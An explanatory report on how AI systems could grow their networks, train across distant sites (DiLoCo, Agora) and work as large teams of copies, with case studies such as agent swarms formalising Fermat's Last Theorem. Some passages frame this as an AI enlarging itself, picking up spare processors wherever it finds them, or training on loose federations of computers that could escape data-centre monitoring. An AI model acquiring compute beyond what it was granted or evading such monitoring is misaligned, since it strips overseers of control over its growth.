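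An AI also has trained habits, such as admitting mistakes or asking before it takes a risky action. A growth method that preserves the network's output keeps these habits exactly as they were at the moment of growth, which training a new successor can't guarantee. It is much less clear whether the habits survive the months of training that follow. The growth experiments by Lok, Wang and Mallik and their colleagues used networks that had only learned to predict text, and measured loss or test scores. A network could also score well on average after losing a habit that the tests didn't cover. These methods don't protect a habit that the further training never exercises, which is one reason an AI might hesitate to enlarge itself.

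The AI at the ports would probably enlarge a copy and keep the original running. It could then test the copy on old and new tasks before giving it control of the cranes, and return to the original if the copy had lost an important ability.

### Memory outside the weights

Much of what an AI needs to remember doesn't have to go into its weights. When the camera in Rotterdam detects a crack, the AI can write the crane's number in a database and look it up before the next lift. The record is useful within seconds, takes no training and can't damage an unrelated skill. Correcting it means changing one line, whereas a fact learned in training may be spread over many weights.

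Memory stored outside the network also remains usable after enlargement. The enlarged network can read the same database as before, and so can a successor with entirely different weights. The enlarged network can't simply reuse the old one's attention cache, though, because further training changes the keys and values that a network computes.

A database helps only if the network finds the right record and understands it. Jin and colleagues describe experts as memory too, but memory that the network uses directly during a forward pass. Records from a database affect an answer only once they are in the context, where they take up space. In Llama 3.1 405B, the attention cache for a 100,000-token manual takes up about 52 gigabytes.

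Tools extend an AI in a similar way. A program that calculates the load on a crane's arm gives the AI an exact answer that its own network might get wrong, and a faster computer can run a more detailed calculation. The extra compute goes into the program, while the network only sets up the problem and uses the result. This is enough for tasks that somebody has already turned into a procedure, but it doesn't help the AI notice a kind of fault that neither the program nor the records describe. Noticing such a fault may require a larger or better-trained network.

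*UpLoop* (2026) explores an option between new weights and outside help, in which a model runs its existing layers repeatedly instead of gaining copies of them. On a mixture of experts with about 7 billion weights, looping raised the average score on 17 tests from 51.0 to 55.0, with gains on every test. A network can thus use some extra compute by running more serial steps per token, but each added step delays the answer.

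## One set of weights learning at several sites

The chips an AI uses to train a new network or enlarge its old one may be spread over several cities. The sites can process different text at the same time and then combine what they have learned. This takes far fewer messages between sites than splitting every layer across them, which would be too slow.

### An exchange after every step

In ordinary data-parallel training, each site has a complete copy of the network, and the sites average their gradients at every step. The copies therefore start each step identical, and apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

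A gradient contains one number for every weight. For a network with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per number, each exchange is 200 gigabytes. If two sites take a step every ten seconds, the link between them must carry 160 gigabits a second continuously. With eight sites in a ring, each site sends 1.75 times as much data, or 280 gigabits a second.

Distance hardly matters, since a delay of a few milliseconds is negligible next to a ten-second step. The obstacle is bandwidth, and exchanging less often is cheaper than laying more cable. If the sites exchange only every 500 steps, they have 5,000 seconds to send the same 200 gigabytes, and 0.32 gigabits a second is enough. But the copies of the weights diverge between exchanges, and the sites need a way to combine 500 steps of separate learning.

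### DiLoCo's two optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses two optimisers. Each site starts from the same weights and trains alone for 500 steps with an inner optimiser, AdamW, the usual choice for language models. The sites then average their changes, and an outer optimiser applies the average to the shared weights. Every site starts the next round from the updated weights.

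Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.00, and one site moves it to 1.10 and another to 1.04. The average change is 0.07, so plain averaging would give 1.07. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses momentum, so it also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If those rounds raised the weight too, the weight ends up above 1.07. If the weight has been moving up and down, the earlier changes mostly cancel out. Plain averaging performed poorly compared with this method.

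In the main experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-weight network trained for 128 rounds and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same compute and text reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. A single copy that made eight times as many updates in sequence did better than either, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

Extra copies soon stopped helping. Perplexity was 14.91 with sixteen copies and 14.96 with sixty-four, even though sixty-four copies used four times as much text and compute. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

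These networks were tiny, so the method also needs testing on larger ones. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training at seven sizes, with an exchange every 30 steps. With eight copies, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than data-parallel training's at 35 million weights and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies, it was slightly lower at the largest size.

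Even a 1.1% higher loss matters. If about a quarter of the 2.4-billion-weight network's loss was reducible, making up the difference would take nearly 30% more compute under the Chinchilla law. The comparison also slightly understates how much splitting the work hurts training, since Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo's outer optimiser helps even with a single copy and nothing to merge. Compared with that single copy, splitting the work eight ways raised the loss by 4.0% at the smallest size and 1.5% at the largest. It is still encouraging that the penalty shrinks with size, because the largest networks have the most need for several sites. DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches, which would push back the latency wall.

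### Across four regions of the United States

The original method pauses training while the weights are exchanged. On a link that carries 0.32 gigabits a second, sending 200 gigabytes takes 5,000 seconds, as long as the training between exchanges, so the chips are idle half the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments, exchanges them at different times and continues training while they are in transit. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that Streaming DiLoCo reached similar quality to earlier methods with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

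All the sites still had to keep in step, so one broken machine could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that removes this requirement. The system has several groups of chips, called learners, and a central program, called the syncer, that runs on ordinary processors. The weights are split into 24 fragments. At each step, the syncer collects one fragment from the learners that are ready, merges their versions and sends the result back. The merged fragment arrives about two steps later and replaces each learner's own version.

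The table gives the bandwidth, in gigabits per second, that a simulated 5-billion-weight network needs to keep its chips busy 95% of the time when a step takes one second.

| Method | Two data centres | Eight data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 113 | 198 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per number | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per number | 0.49 | 0.84 |

In a test on a smaller network, rounding the numbers to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

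The team also trained a 12-billion-weight network on eight learners spread across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on the company's website, gives the bandwidth between sites as 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At two bytes per weight, sending the whole network over such a link would take 38 to 96 seconds, but sending a single fragment takes 1.6 to 4 seconds. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre.

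The post also says that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large data-parallel run would have reserved more bandwidth. So the result shows how well the method works on ordinary links, but the factor of 20 doesn't measure its advantage in general.

The evidence on quality comes from other runs. At 9 billion weights, networks trained with eight learners averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for data-parallel training. They scored lower on images at all three sizes in that series, by about two points at 5 billion weights. The gap closed with more training, and a 2-billion-weight network trained on 1.3 trillion tokens did slightly better than its data-parallel counterpart on both text and images. By contrast, *What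 happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that its version of the method did worse than data-parallel training and that later stages of training did not close the gap.

The team measured tolerance of failures by simulating 1.2 million chips that each break down once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. Eight learners spent 88% of the available time on useful training. A data-parallel system spent 58% if it could continue without its broken chips and 27% if it couldn't. The post uses 27%, but 58% is the fairer comparison. Networks trained through simulated failures scored about as well as those trained without them.

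Learners can also join for part of a run, which would suit an AI that picks up spare processors wherever it finds them. In one experiment, four learners worked throughout and twelve more joined and left along the way. The run took 62% of the time that four learners alone needed for the same total compute, compared with 80% for the data-parallel version.

But learning suffers if the syncer never waits for slower learners. The team ran eight learners on a mixture of faster and slower chips and tried three rules for the syncer. Waiting for all eight left chips idle 16% of the time. Merging as soon as any one learner was ready kept the chips busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%, apparently because most merges then included only one learner's work. A short grace period, long enough for several learners to report, kept the chips busy and brought the score back to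 37.0%.

### Agora and the public internet

*Agora*, by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues at Pluralis Research (2026), describes training over far worse connections. The team trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Outside contributors supplied 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards. About 60 took part at any one time, and the system handled machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times.

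Few of these machines could train a whole network of that size, so Agora combines data parallelism with a pipeline. The network is split into seven blocks of layers, and each machine has a copy of one block. Text passes through one machine per block. Machines with the same block keep their copies similar by averaging a different 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so averaging all the weights takes 400 steps.

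The signals between blocks would normally be too large for home connections. For a text of 4,096 tokens, they total 671 megabits and take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Avraham and colleagues restricted the form of the network's weights so that these signals could be compressed a hundredfold, which cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds.

A machine keeps training while it waits for the group's average, so the average is out of date when it arrives. Suppose a machine sends a weight of 1.00 and the average is 1.06, but the machine has moved its own weight to 1.02 by the time it receives the average. Overwriting the weight with 1.06 would discard the 0.02 change made during the wait. Agora instead adds the difference between the average and the value sent, which gives 1.08. A machine that has just joined has old weights that would set the average back, so it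 takes in averages for 400 steps and then trains on real text for another 100 before its weights are included.

The training loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster, though the reference run covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compressed signals and partial averaging, so the gap reflects the effect of unreliable machines and connections but not the effect of compression. Per unit of available computing power, Agora processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training a similar model. Pluralis provided much of the stability by running the first and last blocks and four machines in each of the other blocks. Only its machines computed the averages.

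Avraham and colleagues argue that larger networks will be easier to train this way, because computation grows faster than communication as layers get wider. Doubling the width makes each token's list of numbers twice as long, so the traffic between blocks doubles. The tables of weights become twice as wide and twice as tall, so the arithmetic quadruples. Each machine then does twice as much work for every byte it sends. If the number of layers in each block also doubles, the work per byte rises to four times the original amount.

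This is true for signals between blocks, but not for averaging. Doubling the width quadruples both the work and the number of weights to exchange, so the ratio of work to traffic stays the same. On the same chips, each step takes four times as long and the machines send four times as much data, so the old link is still fast enough. An owner who adds chips to keep the steps short will also need more bandwidth. Larger batches do help, because they add work to each step without adding weights to exchange.

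Import AI points out that much AI policy relies on watching large data centres, and that loose federations of computers could escape this monitoring. Volunteers are far from being able to do so. The Agora run used about 3 × 10²² operations, and at the same rate a run of 10²⁶ would take over 350 years. An organisation with several ordinary data centres is a more realistic case.

### When copies drift too far apart

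So far, the copies have had little time to drift apart. If copies of the AI that runs the cranes worked in Rotterdam and Singapore for months and learned different things, merging them by averaging their weights could ruin both.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the correct result is six times the input. One copy learns the weights 2 and 3, and another learns −2 and −3. Both copies are always right, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero. If the copies had stayed close, with weights of 2 and 3 in one and 2.2 and 2.73 in the other, the averages would be 2.1 and 2.865, which multiply to about 6.02. Frequent merging works because it keeps the copies close enough that averaging their weights still produces a working network.

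Even copies that stay close tend to change in unrelated directions. Decoupled DiLoCo found that the copies' changes were almost at right angles. If one copy moves a kilometre north and another a kilometre east, their average is only 0.71 kilometres from the start. With sixteen copies, the average moves a quarter as far as each copy did. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore averages the directions and the distances separately, which restores the average change to full length. With sixteen copies, using this method for most of the network raised the average score on image tests from 28.2% to 33.6%.

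People disagree about how far such merging can go. Optimists argue that identical copies can share whatever any of them learns, because a change to one copy's weights can be applied to all the others. They say data-parallel training already combines thousands of small updates at every step, and the only question is how much efficiency is lost when copies exchange updates less often. Sceptics reply that updates from batches of similar text are easy to merge. Training on one task often damages performance on others, so a million copies that have specialised in a million tasks can't simply be merged into one network that is equally good at all of them.

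The experiments support the optimists when the copies are merged often. Douillard and colleagues sorted their training text into eight clusters by content and gave each copy a different one. With merging every 500 steps, the network reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.08 it reached when each copy received a random mixture. Giving the copies different material therefore did no harm. But all the text came from the web, and no copy trained for more than 500 steps between merges. Douillard and colleagues consider a single merge at the end of training inferior.

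Lok's experiment with a small network supports the sceptics, because training on code destroyed most of the network's skill with books. The experiment didn't involve merging, but it shows how much of its old ability a network can lose during long specialised training. The optimists are probably right about copies that merge every hour, and the sceptics are probably right about copies that have spent months apart. We also can't infer much about a million copies from runs with sixteen or sixty-four.

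Plain averaging also dilutes what individual copies learn. If only one copy in a million learns something, averaging divides its change by a million. Lessons that most copies have learned survive, but a rare discovery almost disappears. If only the Rotterdam copy has seen a certain type of crack, averaging is a poor way to teach the others about it.

Distillation avoids both problems. It trains one network to reproduce the answers of another, or of several specialists. The networks can have entirely different weights, because only their answers matter, and a rare discovery can appear in as many training examples as necessary. But distillation takes new training, and it transfers only what the examples bring out. If nobody asks the Rotterdam copy about cracks, the network being trained won't learn what that copy knows about them.

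### A billion copies and one hub

A simpler arrangement keeps all learning in one place. The working copies never change their own weights. They send notable experiences as text to a central cluster, which trains on them and sends the new weights to every copy.

This takes little bandwidth. If a million copies each send 10 kilobytes of text an hour, the hub receives about 22 megabits a second. Sending out the 200 gigabytes of a 100-billion-weight network once an hour takes 0.44 gigabits a second per site, and all the copies at a site can share one delivery. If training has changed only a few of the weights, the hub can send just the differences. With hourly updates, the copies run the same weights and are never much more than an hour or two behind the hub. But each update makes their attention caches out of date, so a copy in the middle of a task has to process its context again or finish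 the task with the old weights.

In one science fiction version of this design, a billion copies regard themselves as one mind. Some send a central hub everything they see and do, while others send summaries without the confidential parts. At the hub, other copies judge how well each one worked and decide how its weights should change. When several copies solve a problem together, the hub trains a single copy to solve it alone. If the main data centre were lost, the remaining copies could still do routine tasks but could hardly think about anything difficult.

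In the story, copies with eventful lives once had too much influence on the training, and the whole system slowly became more willing to take risks, although none of its copies had wanted that. Something similar could plausibly happen in a real system. If a hub trained mostly on unusual cases, its training data would contain far more cracked cranes than sound ones, and the copies at every port might learn to stop lifting at the first scratch. Whoever chooses which experiences reach the hub has a large influence on what the AI becomes.

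Learning in this way tolerates slow links far better than a single act of thought does. A model with its layers split between sites 1,000 kilometres apart spends nearly all its time waiting, because it is delayed at every layer. Two sites that merge their weights every 5,000 seconds lose only a few milliseconds to distance, provided the link has enough bandwidth. Between merges, each site lacks whatever the other has just learned. If the copy in Rotterdam learns to recognise a new kind of crack, a crane in Singapore with the same kind of crack could keep lifting containers for up to 83 minutes, unless somebody sends a message.

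## Thousands of copies on one proof

Copies that never merge their weights can still work together by keeping a shared record. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's Claude used this method to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In a second run, which Anthropic described in November, a thousand copies produced another in just over a day.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, so the general route was already known. Claude had to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, most of which nobody had yet written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has five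 years of funding for the same task. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic reports that in the first few attempts, the agents, which were copies of Claude with tools, had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. These attempts produced about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work.

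Sharing files also causes delays. When an agent changes one file in a large Lean project, the computer has to recheck every file that builds on it. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that other large projects give each agent a separate version of the files and merge the versions through a single queue, which becomes the bottleneck.

Prove2Me, the platform that made the difference, keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. Suppose the agents have to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One agent posts two smaller statements, that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3, and proves that the main statement follows from them. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. Lean can check the sketch before anyone has proved the smaller statements. Two other agents can each prove one, without reading the sketch or each other's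 work. When both succeed, the platform marks the main statement as proved.

This would fail if agents could edit the statements. An agent might change "divisible by 3" to "divisible by 3 if n is", which is easier to prove but useless to the sketch. Prove2Me therefore makes every published statement and sketch permanent. An agent that thinks a statement is false can submit a disproof instead. In one earlier project, an agent built a sketch on a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) that failed in a boundary case. A second agent disproved the lemma, and the first posted a corrected version.

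Together, the statements and sketches form a graph that links each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. An agent that has forgotten the plan, or has just started, can use the graph to find pieces that are ready to work on. It can also search plain-language descriptions for a lemma that somebody has already proved.

### Eleven days in August

With Prove2Me, the agents finished in 11 days. They used about 6 billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof contains 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia helped design the platform, occasionally suggested priorities. Nobody at Anthropic wrote any of the mathematics except a one-line statement of the goal.

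Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, shows that the agents put a lot of effort into checking one another's work. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the last morning, a reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. No agent had yet started on a proof that used the lemma.

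The timeline also shows roughly how fast news travelled. An agent proved the last open statement at 10 pm on the final day, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One agent noticed after 39 seconds, and four more did so over the next minute. Another had searched the graph just before the change registered and did not learn of the proof until it checked again two minutes later. A different agent read the result after 19 minutes and decided to double-check it before reporting it. Each agent learned the news when it happened to check, which is fast enough for a project that takes days but too slow for the crane in Singapore, which had only ten seconds to spare before lifting its container.

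Working separately also produced a lot of repetition. About two weeks later, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. Claude reported that roughly a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and that more than 300 files redeclared the same basic lemma.

### A thousand agents and a database

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, which Anthropic calls a toy experiment. The run used an early version of Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run.

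One agent was the lead, and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to divide up the problem and the helpers to expect work from the lead, but otherwise left them to organise themselves. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents could communicate through a shared database and through Git, a standard system for managing versions of files. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own Git branch, a separate version of the project, and then asked to merge them into the main branch, where a program checked them.

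A Russian article, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, describes how the agents used these tools. In the first ten minutes, the lead created five tables in the database, for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then divided the helpers into groups of 16 or 17, one group for each statement.

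After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead then shelved 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. The team then went back to the harder ones. Over time, the helpers began to create subtasks and claim them without waiting for the lead.

The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's argument depends. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. When almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, by breaking any piece too large into smaller ones. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was complete 18 minutes later.

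A shared task list must keep two agents from taking the same task, and free a task if the agent that took it gets stuck. Infobae's *Crean una herramienta matemática que funciona en tiempo real resolviendo problemas* (2026) describes the simple rules that a public project on whether P equals NP uses for this. An agent can reserve one lemma for up to six hours and has to renew its claim every 45 minutes. If it gives up, it must release the lemma and explain whether the statement looks false or its assumptions too weak, so that the next agent doesn't repeat the failure.

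DAPLab sees the first run as evidence that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The second run partly supports this. The agents managed without Prove2Me, but the lead began by building a cruder substitute for it.

### How much the numbers contributed

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
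| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Model | comparable to Fable 5.1 | early Fable 5.2 |
| Work already done | public Lean libraries | the same kind of libraries, plus definitions, 59 milestones and 47 lemmas |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | database and Git |

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, and the token counts suggest that the larger team was not the only reason. The second team wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, about three times the first team's 23 million, and needed only a third as many tokens in total.

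Extra agents can explain the faster output but probably not the lower token count, since a bigger team usually uses more tokens on coordination and repeats more work. The newer model and the material from the first run are more likely causes. Forty-seven lemmas are few compared with 29,511 theorems, but a single lemma can rest on hundreds of others. The definitions may have saved even more effort, because the first team had to work out how to express many of these concepts in Lean.

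Even the difference in team size is uncertain. If "dozens" means fifty, each agent in the first run averaged about 126 tokens a second, which suggests that some ran several streams of reasoning at once. In the second run, the average was 19 tokens a second, so many helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for a suitable task.

To isolate the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to give the same model the same lemmas and vary only the number of agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own results. On the Prove2Me platform, six agents using recent models formalised a textbook in 151,000 lines, while an earlier project used 30,000 agents with an older model to produce 130,000 lines. Either the platform or the better models may explain the difference. The comparison still shows that the number of agents is a poor predictor of a team's output.

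### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

Finding a new proof is a harder test of teamwork than formalising an old one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) put the number of agents running simultaneously to produce the final proof at around 10,000.

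Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." The newsletter Understanding AI reports that he saw no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents and said 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is expensive.

Later results fit this view. In October, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics on one ranking, presumably from the same model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports that it had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and used an average of three hours' worth of compute per solution. A model that can do this is clearly very good at mathematics without elaborate teamwork, although Navier–Stokes may have been harder than the other problems.

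Brown's 10% is an informal judgement, and it probably refers to ability rather than speed. Understanding AI suggests that a single copy might have found the proof eventually. But 10,000 agents working for three days do as much work as one agent working for 82 years. Even if 99% of that effort was redundant, one agent would have needed about ten months. So using many copies may have contributed little to the idea itself and still be almost the entire reason it was found in September.

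Brown also says that earlier reasoning models worked poorly with other agents because OpenAI had trained them to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

### A shared record and private reasoning

In both Fermat runs, the agents shared statements, proofs, plans and notes. The reasoning behind them stayed in each agent's context unless the agent wrote it down. The agents therefore mostly received finished results from one another, whereas streams that share an attention cache can use one another's half-finished sentences.

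At noon on the tenth day of the first run, one agent handed another a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part and estimated that it would take weeks. The second agent finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because a proof it had written two days earlier contained the hard part in a different form. The first agent evidently didn't know this. If it had given the step to a different agent, the team might have spent much longer on it.

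Agents can share more than this. In Zarov and colleagues' system, every agent has the same weights and can read any teammate's full reasoning. Messages arrive at an agent's next turn, so they never interrupt its current one. But reading takes time and fills the context, so agents choose which discussions to follow in full, which to see only as short previews and which to mute.

Mathematics suits this arrangement because a proof can be very long while its result fits in a few lines. One proof from the tenth day ran to 7,300 lines, but an agent that uses the result needs only the statement. It doesn't need to trust the author either, since Lean has checked the proof. If an attempt fails, the other agents lose only the time spent on it.

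Proof-sketches also let agents work on a chain of reasoning in any order. The Langlands–Tunnell tree was ten levels deep, but agents didn't have to wait for the lemmas at the bottom before working on a theorem at the top. Once an agent had split a statement, others could prove the pieces while the first agent checked that the pieces fitted together. Only the splitting had to happen one level at a time, so the serial part of the work is much shorter than you would expect from the finished argument.

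Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched the original mathematics. This matters less for the lemmas in the Fermat proof, because a badly worded lemma can waste work but can't make a false theorem pass. Every sketch that uses the lemma must still be valid. The final statement is short enough for people to check, and the team confirmed that it implies the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. Because Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, the team also rebuilt the whole proof as one project.

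Software is harder to divide cleanly. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran large groups of agents on a single program. Two planning agents would sometimes unknowingly build the same feature in different places and in different ways. Both versions might work, so tests might not reveal the duplication. Cursor had the agents record their decisions in shared design documents and link the relevant code to them.

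The Fermat agents also had the advantage of being able to take the major steps from published work, and in the second run Anthropic supplied 59 milestones. On an open problem, a team may split a statement into lemmas that are false or no easier to prove than the original. Lean can confirm that the main result would follow from those lemmas, but somebody has to judge whether they are worth a thousand agents' time.

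## How much each extra copy adds

In both Fermat runs, an agent that needed a result could look it up. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) showed that groups do much worse when important facts stay with the members who learned them. Groups of four agents, all running the same model, discussed and then voted on a choice between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had private facts, and pooling them would have shown that the other option was better.

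Four copies of the AI at the ports could face the same problem when they choose a crane for a heavy lift. All four know that crane A is newer than crane B and closer to the ship. One copy has read that A has a crack in its arm, and another knows that B has just had a full overhaul. If the copies discuss only what all four know, they will choose A, even though any copy that knew all the facts would choose B.

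Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of their 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

The groups could have shared the missing facts in a few sentences, so neither compute nor bandwidth held them back. Anthropic compares the failure to human groups, where people don't mention what only they know, or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree. The 17% to 36% overstates the loss in ordinary decisions, because Anthropic arranged the common facts to mislead, whereas shared facts usually support the right choice.

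Telling agents to believe whoever disagrees wouldn't solve the problem. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, which the agent could discover only by noticing that reports conflicted. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent does badly in this test if it accepts every surprising report, and badly in the group decision if it ignores them. Mythos 5 did best in both, so better judgement in each copy seems to reduce the drawbacks of having several.

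### Eighty agents and one game

Agents that build something together constantly depend on one another. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to write a text-based fantasy browser game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. To add work to the main version, an agent had to open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes.

Anthropic measured what fraction of these requests the swarm merged and how much the agents shared code. An agent's code-sharing score is zero if it wrote every line of its files itself, and close to one if it mostly makes small changes to files others wrote.

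As the swarms grew, they merged a smaller fraction of their work. The drop was steep for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but many conflicted with one another and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

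All the games were bad. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their interfaces were confusing, so we can't learn from the experiment how much an eightieth agent adds to a good product. It does show why activity is a poor measure of a team, since 980 proposals took a great deal of computation and most of Opus 4.6's proposals never became part of the game.

Searching for security flaws requires less coordination, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and 15 open-source projects to search, and asked them to review one another's findings. It compared them with independent agents, each assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (3.2 per million).

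Much of this advantage came from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. A better control would have let the independent agents search anywhere too. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

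### One budget, divided among several agents

Adding agents usually adds compute, which makes it hard to tell what teamwork itself contributes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) held total compute constant, so each member of a team had less to work with than a single agent did. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same prompts and tools throughout.

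There were four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers at the end. In the second, a coordinating agent, called an orchestrator, handed out the work and checked it. In the other two, the agents talked to each other directly, one with an orchestrator and one without.

On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On finding information on the web, teams whose agents talked directly to each other did 9.2% better than a single agent. On a planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so if one agent solved 40% of the planning problems, a 70% drop would leave the team solving 12%.

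Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax." A single agent has its whole history in one context, but a team has to compress that history into messages, which lose detail and use tokens that could have gone into the work. In planning, each step depends on the exact result of the last, so a lost detail can ruin every later step. Independent agents also amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator that checked results before combining them.

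Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent already solved more than 45% of a task, because there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead was just as large. The 45% is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains just 37% of the variation in performance. That model is better at ranking team structures, and it identified the best one for 87% of the combinations it hadn't seen. The experiments used AI models from 2025 or earlier. Coordination overhead may have fallen since then, because OpenAI now trains some of its models to cooperate, but training can't let agents work in parallel on steps that must be done in order.

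### Ten teams of ten

Copies can also be useful without cooperating. If a program can score every attempt, an owner can run a hundred copies separately and keep the best result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with teamwork on 12 tasks, from writing fast code for graphics chips to formalising mathematics. Most of the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and each ran for 12 hours.

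A total of 100 agents could work separately, in ten teams of ten or as a single team of 100. Team members shared a forum but had no manager or assigned roles. In every case, only the best solution counted. The table shows five of the tasks, each with its own scale.

| Task | Average agent | Average team of ten | Best of ten teams compared with best of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising Carleson's theorem | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188% |
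| Classifying nodes in a graph | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17% |
| Exploiting a browser flaw | 3.75 | 5.40 | +17% |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.3 | +0.7% |
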